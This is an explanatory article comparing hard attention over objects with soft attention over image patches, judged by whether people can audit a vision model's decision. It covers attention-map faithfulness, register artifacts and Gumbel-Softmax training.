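# Hard attention over objects and soft attention over image patches: which gives explanations that people can check?

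## The two designs and what an audit asks

Attention is a component of a neural network that sets how much each part of the input counts towards the output. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey by de Santana Correia and Colombini, describes it as producing a mask that either selects parts of the input or turns them up and down. Because the mask is a set of numbers, anyone can print it out or draw it over the picture. Engineers often offer it as an explanation, inferring that the model must have based its answer on the parts it gave the most weight. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on the design. Two sharply different designs in vision models are soft attention over image patches and hard attention over objects.

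A model that labels scenes "safe" or "unsafe" is given a photograph of a kitchen counter with a kettle, a knife and a cloth on it, and labels it "unsafe". If the model uses soft attention over patches, it first cuts the photograph into fixed squares, called patches, without regard to what they show. A three-by-three grid, for example, gives nine patches. A neural network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing its content. The attention component scores the nine vectors, and the softmax function converts the scores into nine weights that are all above zero and sum to one. The model then multiplies each vector by its weight, adds the results into one blended vector and computes its answer from that vector.

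Suppose the weights, row by row from the top, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.02; 0.08, 0.31, 0.20; 0.04, 0.22, 0.05. The centre square (0.31) holds the side of the kettle and a corner of the cloth. The rest of the cloth is in the square to the right of the centre (0.20), and most of the knife is in the square below the centre (0.22). A heat map of these weights shows a single warm area over the middle of the counter. The weights are consistent with either explanation of why the kitchen is unsafe, the knife or the cloth touching a hot kettle.

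Hard attention over objects leaves a much shorter record. An earlier stage, such as an object detector or a learned module like slot attention, splits the scene into objects and describes each one with an object vector, or slot. The attention component then picks exactly one of them. Its weights are one-hot, meaning that one weight is 1 and the rest are 0 (for example, kettle 0, knife 1, cloth 0). Only the knife's vector goes on to the rest of the model, so the record is "object 2", and a detector or a person has to supply the name "knife". The part that picks is called the selector, and the part that answers from what it receives is called the predictor. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) uses the same division in medicine, putting a small selector of image tiles in front of an existing classifier for pathology slides. Sparse attention falls between soft and hard attention, because many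 of its weights are exactly zero but several items may share the rest.

### How soft attention became the usual choice

Hard attention is the older idea in vision. According to *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019), researchers in the late 1980s were building artificial foveas, controllers that pick out parts of an image for processing. The best-known version from the deep-learning era is the glimpse model in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014). At each step, the model takes in a small area around one point, updates its internal state and chooses the next point. It never receives the whole image at full resolution. On 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, it had an error rate of 1.29% with six glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 1.35% for a plain network that received every pixel.

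A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built soft and hard attention into the same caption-writing model in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Their network describes an image by 196 vectors, one per cell of a 14-by-14 grid. Before each word of the caption, it computes a weight αᵢ for every vector aᵢ. The soft variant passes on the weighted sum, α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α₁₉₆a₁₉₆. The hard variant treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random and passes on only that location's vector. A weight of 0.31 therefore means a 31% share of the blend in the soft variant and a 31% chance of being the one vector passed on in the hard variant. Averaged over many draws, the hard variant's output approaches the soft variant's blend.

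Soft attention won because it was easier to train, not because it was more accurate. Hard attention matched or beat it on every BLEU score that Xu and colleagues reported (BLEU counts word sequences that a caption shares with human captions). On the large COCO dataset, for example, hard attention scored 25.0 for four-word sequences and soft attention 24.3, though soft attention did better on the METEOR caption score, 23.90 against 23.04. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. Ordinary backpropagation works for soft attention because a small change in a weight slightly changes the blend. In hard attention, the same change either switches the pick to another item or leaves it as it was, so no gradient passes through. Mnih and colleagues and Xu and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error rule that samples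 choices and makes the ones that preceded a good result more likely. Its gradient estimates are noisy. Mnih and colleagues mention in a footnote that they struggled to learn a choice among more than 25 discrete locations. Xu and colleagues added several stabilisers, one of which was to feed the model the blend instead of a pick about half the time, so even their hard-attention model was trained partly with soft attention.

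According to Elsayed and colleagues, by 2019 soft attention was popular in captioning, visual question answering and language models, while work on hard attention had mostly stayed with simple datasets such as digits. Hard attention has since become easier to train through relaxations such as Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a random one-hot choice with a smooth approximation. Huijben, Kool and colleagues review these methods in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2022).

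### Two changes at once

Going from nine weights to the word "knife" replaces soft attention with hard attention and patches with objects. Either change can be made without the other, so if the second record is easier to check, we cannot tell from this comparison alone which change made it easier.

The literature tends to treat attention over objects as hard and attention over grids as soft. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) sorts models into "soft, grid-based" and "hard, object-based" attention, as if these were the only options. It classes the model from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) as "hard". In that model, an object detector proposes boxes around objects and other salient regions, and softmax then spreads weight over all of the boxes, so the attention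 that responds to the question is soft. The confusion is understandable, since Anderson and colleagues describe the detector stage as effectively a "hard" attention mechanism because it keeps only a few of the many possible boxes.

Real systems use the other combinations too. PrediNet, from *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2019), uses soft attention over patches and treats a weighted sum of all the patch vectors as an "object". The Saccader model of Elsayed and colleagues uses hard attention over patches. It picks from 361 overlapping windows of 77 by 77 pixels, one at a time, and averages the class scores from the windows it has picked. The game-playing agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) uses hard attention over objects. It cuts each video frame into regions of uniform colour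 and picks exactly one. These "proto-objects" are cruder than a kettle or a knife, but they follow the content of the frame.

| | Soft: all items share the weight | Hard: one item takes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | PrediNet (Shanahan and colleagues). Kitchen record: nine weights, the largest 0.31 | Saccader (Elsayed and colleagues). Kitchen record: "bottom-centre square", perhaps followed by further picks |
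| Objects | Detector boxes with softmax weights (Anderson and colleagues). Kitchen record: kettle 0.25, knife 0.60, cloth 0.15 | Proto-object agent (Pinto and Tavares). Kitchen record: "knife" |

Pinto and Tavares trained the agent by evolutionary search, without gradients. The planning system in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019) is closer to the Gumbel-Softmax design. It uses attention trained with Gumbel-Softmax to extract one object vector from several, and it takes pre-segmented objects as input.

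Some systems are easy to put in the wrong category. In *pix2rule*, Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) contrast their one-hot choice of "objects" with PrediNet's soft attention over patches, but their objects are the nine cells of a 3-by-3 grid. Every shape in their test images fits inside a cell. On a kitchen photograph, the same method would pick a square with half a kettle in it. An object-level record can also come from a model that works from patches and has no objects. *OGAM* (2026) monitors robot-control models by taking a map of attention over patches, weighted by each patch's influence on the action, and overlaying object outlines from a separate source. Each object gets credit for the part of a patch that it covers. If the kettle filled half of the centre square in the kitchen photograph and the cloth a fifth, they would receive 0.155 and 0.062 of the square's 0.31.

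A fair test would change either the type of attention or the units it selects from, and hold the other fixed. A few studies come close. *Relationships from Entity Stream* (2019) compares soft and one-hot attention over the same patches. It gives a practical reason for preferring one-hot attention, which is that with soft weights the network could "cheat" at counting by attending to all the square shapes at once and measuring the response. *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models* (2022) keeps the object slots fixed and compares hard and soft ways of attaching an action to them. Anderson and colleagues kept the attention soft and replaced grid cells with detector regions, which raised their captioning score on the CIDEr scale from 105.4 to 113.5. That gain in caption quality is little evidence of whether people can check the explanations. The detector had also trained on some 98,000 densely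 annotated images, so the shape of the regions may not explain the whole gain. Pinto and Tavares keep the attention hard and replace patches with proto-objects, but the number of items passed on also changes, from ten in the patch-based agent to one in theirs.

### What it means to audit a decision

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models, explain why confusing the two is dangerous. For example, a judge might receive a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

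They also warn against trusting a model merely because its makers call it inherently interpretable, since that claim needs the same tests as any other. The warning matters most for hard attention, whose appeal rests on such a claim. Elsayed and colleagues write that selecting parts of the input provides "interpretability by design". Four questions determine whether a design makes a decision auditable.

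1. What reached the predictor?
2. Did the design keep everything else out?
3. Why did the selector choose this item?
4. Can a person who sees the record predict the model's output, or correct it?

In the kitchen example, the soft model's predictor received a blend of nine vectors, and the hard model's received one vector labelled "knife". But a label can understate or overstate the information a vector contains. In the captioning model of Xu and colleagues, the image areas that feed neighbouring grid cells overlap heavily, so the vector for one square also carries information about the squares around it. The agent of Pinto and Tavares has the opposite problem, because a viewer sees a highlighted patch of grass or track, but the controller receives only two numbers, the coordinates of the patch's centre.

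A one-hot weight does not show whether other information reached the model. Xu and colleagues set the starting state of their caption writer from the average of all 196 vectors, in both the hard and soft variants. The record of the hard pick for each word is correct, but the model already had a summary of the whole image before the first word. Saccader is stricter, because each class score it averages comes from a single window of 77 by 77 pixels. Soft attention never fully excludes anything, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that a decision may still rest on features with small weights. The soft version of the pathology selector reduces the weight of unselected tiles but leaves them in the sequence, while the hard version uses a strict yes-or-no mask.

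It is harder to find out why the selector made a choice, because it usually has access to more of the image than the predictor does. In Saccader, the network that picks the windows draws on a wider area than the one that classifies them. Elsayed and colleagues argue that this does not harm interpretability, since classification still uses only the small windows. Their argument is fair as to what reached the predictor, but it doesn't explain why the selector picked those windows. The choice can also carry information itself. Pinto and Tavares note that the two halves of the agent evolve an implicit "agreement" in which the selector always picks the same kind of region, so the controller can act on coordinates alone, without any description of what is there. In the kitchen, a selector that had already found the cloth against the hot kettle could pass on the knife as a signal, and the record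 would still be "knife".

The question about people calls for experiments with people. In one common form, forward simulation, participants see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's output. Correcting an explanation is more demanding. Someone who reads "knife" might object that it is a butter knife, or move the knife out of the picture and check whether the label changes. Jacovi and Goldberg caution about a looser measure, which is how well people do their own task with the explanation's help. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

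A record can also be exact about the items and still be of little use to a reader. Cingillioglu and Russo extracted a logical rule from one trained model over the items it had picked. They identified the relation in that rule whose removal reduced accuracy most, by 18% on a sample of 64 images. They then plotted pairs of items for which the relation held and pairs for which it did not, but found no pattern of shape, colour or position that distinguished them.

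## What a soft attention map over image patches shows

A soft attention map shows the weights a model used to average its patch vectors at one point in its computation. Models usually compute these weights with scaled dot-product attention, one of two versions of attention that *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested on text models. Scaled dot-product attention has four steps.

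1. The model computes a query, a vector that represents what it needs at this point. In a captioning model, the query depends on the words written so far.
2. From each patch vector, the model computes a key, which it will compare with the query, and a value, which holds the content it may pass on.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of the key's length. The division stops scores from growing just because the vectors are long.
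4. As before, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model adds up the weighted values.

With query q, keys kᵢ, values vᵢ and d numbers in each key, the formula is:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Suppose each key for the kitchen photograph has four numbers, so √d is 2. The query's dot product is 4.97 with the centre patch's key and 0 with each of the other eight keys. Dividing by √d gives scores of 2.485 and 0. The exponential of 2.485 is about 12 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the total is 12 + 8 = 20. The centre patch gets a weight of 12/20 = 0.60 and every other patch gets 1/20 = 0.05. On the heat map, the centre patch, which shows the side of the kettle, is bright and the other eight are dim.

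### A large weight can make a small contribution

The heat map shows the weights, but the model's answer also depends on the values. Suppose the rest of the model just adds up the evidence for "unsafe" and answers "unsafe" when the total is above 1.2. Each patch then contributes its weight multiplied by the evidence in its value.

| Patch | Weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (kettle, corner of the cloth) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
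| Below the centre (most of the knife) | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.60, so the label is "unsafe", and most of the total comes from the knife patch, which is dim on the heat map. If we delete the centre patch and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the total rises to 2.50 and the label stays the same. If we delete the knife patch instead, the total falls to 0.63 and the label changes to "safe". Anyone relying on the heat map would have predicted the opposite. A patch can also push the model towards "safe", for instance by showing a sheath on the blade. Because weights are always positive, that patch could be just as bright as one that pushes the model towards "unsafe".

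In this toy model, we could repair the map by showing the contributions instead of the weights. Repairing the map is harder in real models because they compute many sets of weights. Each set comes from a head, which has its own queries and keys, and the heads are stacked in layers. The captioning models trained in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) have four layers of eight heads in the part that writes text, which gives 32 maps for every word. A single map therefore shows either one chosen head or an average of several.

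Some information also bypasses attention. Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind most current image and language models, adds its input to the output of its attention step, so a patch vector can reach the next layer whatever the attention weights are. Attention rollout, a popular method, combines the layers into one map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its formula as a product over the layers of (A + I)/2, where A is a layer's table of attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the bypass. If one patch gives another a weight of 0.60 and itself 0.05, rollout assigns 0.30 to the other patch and 0.525 to the patch itself. The even split between attention and bypass is set by convention rather than measured. Rollout also assumes that weights are proportional to how much of each vector enters the mix, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes, and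 the knife patch is an example of how that can mislead. An alternative, relevance propagation, traces the score for a label backwards through the whole network, including the parts outside attention.

### Patch vectors hold more than their patch

The vector for one place in the image may also describe other places, as with the overlapping grid cells in the captioning model of Xu and colleagues. Jain and Wallace found signs of the same problem in text. They ranked the words in each input by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word would alter the prediction, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions before the attention step, so each word's vector can hold information about all the other words. When this model classified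 posts as hockey or baseball, the average correlation was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. It rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately, and the simpler network had the higher correlation on every dataset they tested. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing information between words before the attention step causes the mismatch.

Vision transformers mix a great deal of information between patches, because in each layer every patch vector can draw on all the others. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) took a single patch vector at random from the output of a large DINOv2 model, which had been trained on images without labels. They then trained a simple classifier to name the category of the whole image from that vector alone. With ordinary patches, it chose the right one of 1,000 categories 65.8% of the time.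 A small square of a photograph rarely shows enough for that, so the vector must contain information from elsewhere in the image. In the kitchen, the vector for the kettle patch could include information about the knife below it.

### Stray bright patches in the background

That study mainly examined a more extreme case. About 2% of the patch vectors in the large DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours, and many large vision transformers had similar bright spots in their attention maps. A simple classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors, but only 22.8% of the time from the long ones. But the long vectors were better for classifying the whole image, with an accuracy of 79.1% against 17.1% on a dataset of aircraft types. Darcet and colleagues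 interpret this as the model reusing patches with little useful content to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on a blank part of a worktop could be where the model stores information about the whole kitchen.

To fix this, they retrained the models with a few extra input vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The stray patches disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

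Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to do this without retraining. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, they traced the stray patches to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By editing such neurons while the model ran, they could move the bright spots to any patches, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Moving the spots to an added blank vector outside the image left accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% for one model and 76.4% for a larger one. The position of these spots therefore doesn't show which part of the image supported the answer.

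A bright spot can mark a place whose content the model has lost. Jiang and colleagues tested a related model on images of objects with misleading words written on them. The words made it misidentify the objects 50.5% of the time. Moving the stray spots onto the writing reduced this to 7.5%. They also found that stray patches in the image part of a chatbot-style model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, produced false bright spots in the maps of its language part. Adding a blank vector removed these false spots and left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

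An auditor can't easily tell which maps have this problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication, confirmed the main findings but found exceptions to several of them. Some small models have stray patches too. Some bright spots in attention maps don't correspond to unusually long vectors, so screening for length would miss them. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, the long vectors cluster on meaningful regions instead of blank ones. The cause is still unknown.

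It is also unclear what the stray patches do. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) broke down the vectors in a small DINOv2 model into simpler features. The features of the longest patch vectors were mostly about background and texture. Removing the five most active ones changed the model's representation of the image by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for register features. This seems to conflict with the idea that stray patches store information about the whole image, but the choice of model weakens the evidence. Darcet and colleagues found stray patches only in the three largest DINOv2 models, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also found none in the small one. Varma and colleagues studied the longest 2.37% of the small model's patch vectors, which may not be the same as the stray patches found in larger models.

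### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute over attention maps is about text models. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained models and left everything else fixed. In one test they shuffled the weights among the words. In another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many inputs in their datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, for example, the model had put a lot of weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was a task of spotting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model had found diabetes, usually from a few telltale words, changing the weights did change the output.

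These experiments show that we can't conclude from a bright region on the map that the model gave its answer because of what is there, since another map would have produced the same answer. They don't show that the model's actual weights had no influence. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a model's own attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance.

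Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from the rankings but objected to the altered weights. A model learns its attention component together with its other parts, so weights inserted by hand separately for each input don't come from any real model. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make it false.

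In their own tests, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all, by giving every word the same weight and retraining. On two news tasks, F1 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both tasks, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

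Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while producing different attention maps. This was harder than altering the weights for one input at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, a rival had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different maps. They also tested the weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's weights. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show which words produced a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the rival models are a reason for caution for anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

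The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that different maps can go with the same predictions, and the rest of the argument is largely about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to audits, which need faithfulness, but it is less clear how much further it extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training rival models failed to produce different maps for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the early evidence came from text classifiers. It tests language models instead, redirecting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpreting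 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also favours direct intervention, in which researchers remove a component and measure what changes. The overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still treats the matter as an open research question.

Jain and Wallace suggested hard, sparse attention as a possible solution, because the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". Their own BiLSTM results give reason for caution, because if a word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, selecting only that word doesn't exclude that information.

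### Soft attention at its best

Soft attention is most informative when the part of the model that decides has no other access to the image. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built agents of this kind for 57 Atari games. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each with a key and a value. A second network, which chooses the actions, sends four queries based on its own memory and receives four weighted averages. The steps are the same as in the formula above, except that the agent doesn't divide by √d. The second network gets information about the current screen only through those four averages. The agents still played well, with a median score of 407% on a scale where 100% is human level, compared with 284.5% for a standard network without this restriction.

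Mott and colleagues also tested whether dim areas mattered. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and had the agents play four games again. The agents scored about as well as before. In the kitchen example, the same test would have shown that the map was misleading. It would set the weights of all eight dim patches to zero, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.60. The total would then fall from 1.60 to 1.00, and the label would change to "safe". The test takes little effort, and anyone who presents a soft attention map as an explanation could run it. But it measures scores over whole games, so a few individual actions may still have depended on dim areas.

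In another test, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in the submarine game Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The shot had no effect because the fish wasn't part of the game, so the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to what is on the screen instead of replaying memorised moves. It is weaker evidence about the attention map, because an agent without attention might have fired at the fish too.

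The agents also attended to spots that no object had reached yet, which would be hard to record as a choice among objects. In Breakout, attention settled on a point in the ball's path, and the agent moved when the ball got there. In Space Invaders, attention rested on spots beside the player's ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip wires".

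Mott and colleagues say that the maps don't necessarily tell "the whole story". The vision network combines neighbouring areas and retains information from earlier frames, so the value at one position can contain information about more than what is there now. The second network also has its own memory and receives the previous action and reward. The maps are good evidence of where on the grid the agent's information came from, but they don't show what that information was or how the agent used it.

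### Do the maps match where people look?

Another common check is to compare attention maps with human attention. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked people questions about blurred photographs and had them rub with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed. The researchers ranked the areas of each image by human and by machine attention. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the human ranking, compared with 0.62 between one person and another. A program that predicts where people tend to look in a picture, without knowing the question, reached 0.49.

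Much of that program's success came from favouring the centre of the image. When Das and colleagues kept only the cases where people had not favoured the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06, while the best model's was 0.11. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, object that mouse movements are a noisy substitute for eye movements and that dropping cases this way biases the sample. They still found a gap between machine and human attention when they used eye-tracking data for three other vision tasks.

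Christian and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 people who described 200 photographs, and compared their gaze with the attention of four captioning models. In the two models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older type of network, attention matched people's gaze 81–89% as well as one person's gaze matched another's. For the two that used transformers, the figure was 47–74%, even though the researchers had picked the best-matching of the 32 attention heads for each task. These percentages sound high partly because people agreed so little with one another, with an average correlation of only about 0.25.

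The LSTM models' maps matched gaze best, but their attention, averaged over the words of a caption, was spread almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The comparison with gaze uses only the order of the weights, so tiny differences count as much as large ones. Because the weights are so even, the blend is close to a plain average of the whole image, and the map shows very little about what the model selected.

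A match with human gaze is evidence only that a map is plausible, because the comparison doesn't test what the model used. Maps made without any model can match human gaze very well. When the task was to say what someone in the photograph was paying attention to, a map that marked all the people reached 98% of the human level, more than any of the four trained models. When the task was to describe the scene, a map of where people had looked in the other photographs reached 94%, again more than any of the trained models. Conversely, if a model labelled kitchens "unsafe" because of the colour of the wall tiles, a faithful map would highlight the tiles and match human gaze badly.

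## How Gumbel-Softmax trains a model to pick one item

No gradient passes through a hard pick, so a model that picks a single object needs an extra technique for training. An auditor needs to know about this technique because the model can work differently in training and in use.

Suppose the selector gives the kettle, knife and cloth probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and passes on the most probable object, the kettle. This operation is called argmax. If we raise the knife's probability to 0.31, the selector still passes on the kettle, so the output doesn't show whether a bigger increase would help. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, point out that the derivative of argmax is zero except where the winner changes, where it is undefined.

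The selector could instead draw an object at random, using the same probabilities. The average error over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a useful gradient, but a single draw still switches abruptly from one object to another. REINFORCE estimates that gradient, but its estimates are noisy. In November 2016, two groups independently published a smoother solution. Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, called it Gumbel-Softmax, which became the usual name.

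### The Gumbel-max trick

The first step is to rewrite the random draw so that the randomness is separate from everything the model learns. For each item i, we draw a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and turn it into "Gumbel noise", gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). We then add the noise to the logarithm of the item's probability πᵢ and pick the item with the largest sum:

pick = argmaxᵢ (log πᵢ + gᵢ)

This picks item i with probability exactly πᵢ. To see why, think of a race between alarm clocks. The sum log πᵢ + gᵢ is largest for the item whose value of (−log uᵢ)/πᵢ is smallest. That value behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random with rate πᵢ. The probability that item i's alarm goes off first is therefore:

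P(i first) = ∫₀^∞ πᵢ exp(−πᵢt) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−πⱼt) dt = πᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼ = πᵢ

The first factor in the integral is the probability density of alarm i going off at time t, and the product is the probability that no other alarm has gone off by then. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one.

The table shows one draw for the kitchen photograph, with noise values of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The last three rows use the formula given next.

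| | Kettle | Knife | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| log π | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise g | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Sum | −0.31 | 0.30 | −2.60 |
| Relaxed weight, temperature 10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Relaxed weight, temperature 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Relaxed weight, temperature 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

The knife has the largest sum, so this draw picks it, although the kettle is twice as probable. Over many draws, the kettle would have the largest sum 60% of the time, the knife 30% and the cloth 10%.

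The noise doesn't depend on anything the model learns. Once we have drawn it, the three sums change smoothly with the probabilities, so only the argmax still blocks the gradient.

### Replacing argmax with softmax

The second step replaces argmax with softmax. Each item gets a relaxed weight yᵢ, which depends on a temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

At a high temperature the weights are nearly equal. As the temperature falls towards zero, they approach a one-hot choice of the winner. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit, which relies on exact ties having probability zero. The temperature never changes the order of the sums, so the knife always has the largest weight in this draw. Maddison and colleagues prove more generally that rounding a relaxed draw to one-hot picks item i with probability πᵢ at any temperature.

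The predictor receives a blend whenever the temperature is above zero. At temperature 1, the blend is 62% knife, 34% kettle and 3% cloth. Plain Gumbel-Softmax training is therefore a noisy form of soft attention. The blog post *Gumbel Softmax*, which explains the method using a network that must attend to one object in an image, lists this blending as one of the method's drawbacks.

### Straight-through training

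Jang and colleagues also describe a variant for models that must pass on a discrete choice during training. The model uses the one-hot pick to compute its output, so the predictor receives only the knife's vector. It then computes the gradient as if it had used the relaxed weights of 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03. The kettle's score can therefore rise if moving the output towards the kettle's vector would reduce the error, even though the predictor never received that vector.

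The straight-through gradient is the gradient of a computation that the model didn't perform. Maddison and colleagues note that straight-through methods work well in practice, but that nobody had shown that their gradients estimate the gradient of any particular objective. By contrast, plain Gumbel-Softmax gradients are correct on average for the blended model.

Straight-through training can still be essential. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) uses it to train a system that turns human movement into a sequence of discrete codes. Without it, the error in reconstructing movements rose from 0.3589 to 0.9908, and the system left 323 of its 512 codes unused.

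### What belongs in the record

In the example draw, the relaxed weights favour the knife, but a deployed model that drops the noise picks the kettle, which has the highest probability. An auditor given the relaxed weights from training would record "knife" for a decision that the model based on the kettle. The probabilities could also mislead the auditor into thinking that the knife supplied 30% of the evidence, when the predictor received nothing from it. The record therefore has to name the item that the deployed model passed to the predictor.

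Designers can keep or drop the noise in the deployed model. Jang and colleagues evaluated their models with random samples, rounded to one-hot. GeoMotionGPT adds noise only in training and uses plain argmax afterwards, so the same input always gives the same codes. The *Gumbel Softmax* post argues for dropping the noise at test time unless the application benefits from randomness, such as a recommendation system that should avoid repeating itself. If the model kept the noise, two runs on the kitchen photograph would pick different objects 54% of the time. Each run's record could be correct, but someone who reran the model to check it would often get a different object. To make the decision reproducible, the operator would have to save the noise along with the record.

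A harder case is a model whose published record is discrete although the model itself isn't. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to write small programs from examples of inputs and outputs, in a language of 512 tokens that the network invents. The paper prints the program for shifting a list eight places to the left as "231 231 231 231 476 476", where token 231 shifts by one place and token 476 by two. At test time, however, the network runs the relaxed weights, because switching to discrete tokens then might change the result. The printed program is a rounded version of what ran, so it may be a good summary, but it is weaker evidence than a log of discrete tokens that the network executed.

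A model can also make a truly discrete choice that covers only part of its decision. *Recursive Visual Attention in Visual Dialog* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers a series of questions about a picture. For the question "Are they on or off?", the system makes a one-hot choice of an earlier question that explains "they", such as "How many lamps are there?". It then spreads soft attention over 36 regions of the image and mixes the attention maps from the two questions. A log of the earlier question shows exactly how the system interpreted "they", but not which lamp, if any, determined the answer.

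### Setting the temperature

At a high temperature, the gradients are accurate for the blended model but poor for the one-hot model, which is the bias of the method. At temperature 10, the predictor gets a nearly even mixture of kettle, knife and cloth, so it learns to interpret mixtures that it will never receive in use.

A low temperature brings the blend close to one-hot but makes the gradients erratic. As an item's score changes, its weight changes at a rate of yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ. For the knife in the worked draw, this rate is 0.23 at temperature 1 and 0.023 at temperature 0.1. In a draw where two items almost tie, each weight is about 0.5, and the rate is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 2.5 at temperature 0.1. At low temperatures, most draws therefore give the selector almost no gradient, while a few near-ties give it a large one.

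The usual compromise is annealing, or starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. One schedule that Jang and colleagues used was τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt)), where t is the number of training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature falls to 0.5 after about 7,000 steps at the faster rate or 69,000 at the slower one, then stays there. At 0.5, the worked draw gives the knife 0.77 and the kettle 0.23, so the model still uses a noticeable blend at the end of training.

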